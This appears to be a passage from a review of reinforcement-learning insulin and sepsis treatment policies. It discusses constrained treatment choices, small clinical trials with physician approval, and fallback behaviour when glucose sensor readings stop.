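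One remedy is to allow only treatments that clinicians have used in similar cases. Zhao and colleagues describe such a method for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It compares each patient with the 300 most similar ones and permits only treatments that physicians chose for at least four of them (more than 1%). This avoids the most speculative recommendations, but it would also rule out any better treatment that physicians have rarely tried. Four cases are too few to establish that a treatment is safe.

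Zhang and colleagues added intensive-care records to their simulated training data, even though intensive-care patients are much sicker than people at home and receive insulin differently. The added records improved control of the virtual patients, raising time in range from 75.1% to 77.6%, but this does not show that the controller would work in intensive care or for real patients at home.

### Trials in people

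Wang and colleagues then tested their policy in a 2022 trial of 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, which lasted up to five days for each patient. The policy recommended insulin doses, which the physician in charge confirmed twice a day and could reject. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 200 mg/dL | 155 mg/dL |
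| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below range | 1.2% | 1.3% |

None of the 16 patients had a severe low, and glucose control improved without more time below range. This is encouraging, but with so few patients, the true share who would have a severe low during such a stay could still be as high as 17%.

The trial had no control group, so it cannot show that the policy caused the improvement. The patients received standard hospital meals and close supervision, which can improve glucose control on their own. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues assumed that clinicians adjusting the doses would lower average glucose by 45 mg/dL, and in the trial it fell by exactly that amount. Showing any added benefit would require a randomised comparison with ordinary care.

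The trial also tested the policy and the physicians together. If the 9.8% of recommendations that physicians rejected included the most dangerous ones, the policy alone would have been less safe. The results therefore support using the policy as an adviser, but not as a controller that delivers insulin without approval.

Before the trial, an expert panel had compared the policy's doses with those of 15 physicians. The policy's doses differed from the panel's own recommendations by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior ones. This suggests that the policy could help less experienced doctors. But agreement with experts does not show how patients would respond, and a policy that finds a better dose than the experts would score worse on this measure.

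The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes another trial, a randomised crossover pilot in which a neural network controlled insulin delivery. Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with an established MPC controller, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% and 1.8% respectively. Each participant used both controllers, which makes the comparison much fairer than one between the first and last day of a hospital stay. The network's main advantage was that it needed a sixth of the computation. The trial compared how the two controllers dosed insulin and did not test whether a controller can learn safely by experimenting on patients.

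### When sensor readings stop

Commercial artificial pancreas systems use established algorithms such as PID and MPC. When sensor readings stop for more than a short time, these systems typically return to a preset basal rate and alert the patient. The basal rate is a suitable baseline policy because it does not depend on the sensor and still supplies insulin. But it does not correct for earlier doses. If a patient's glucose is 100 mg/dL and one excess unit of insulin is still active, their glucose will fall to about 60 mg/dL at the usual basal rate. The patient therefore has to check their glucose another way and eat if necessary.

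Even brief gaps in sensor readings can cause problems for a controller that has no separate fallback. When Zhang and colleagues randomly removed 5% of readings, about 14 a day, average time below range rose from 3.8% to 9.2%. For the worst-affected fifth of patients, it rose from 11% to 37.4%, which is about nine hours a day below range. They name an explicit fallback for missing readings as a priority for further work.

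Some commercial systems adapt while in use, for example by updating their estimate of the patient's daily insulin needs. This changes a setting within a fixed algorithm rather than experimenting with doses. Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016), in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, explored a similar role for reinforcement learning, with a learner that adjusts each patient's basal rate and insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio once a day. A designer can limit these daily changes and check them against the previous day's readings more easily than hundreds of separate doses. But a wrong setting affects every dose until the next adjustment, so the system still needs a way to reduce or stop insulin in the meantime.
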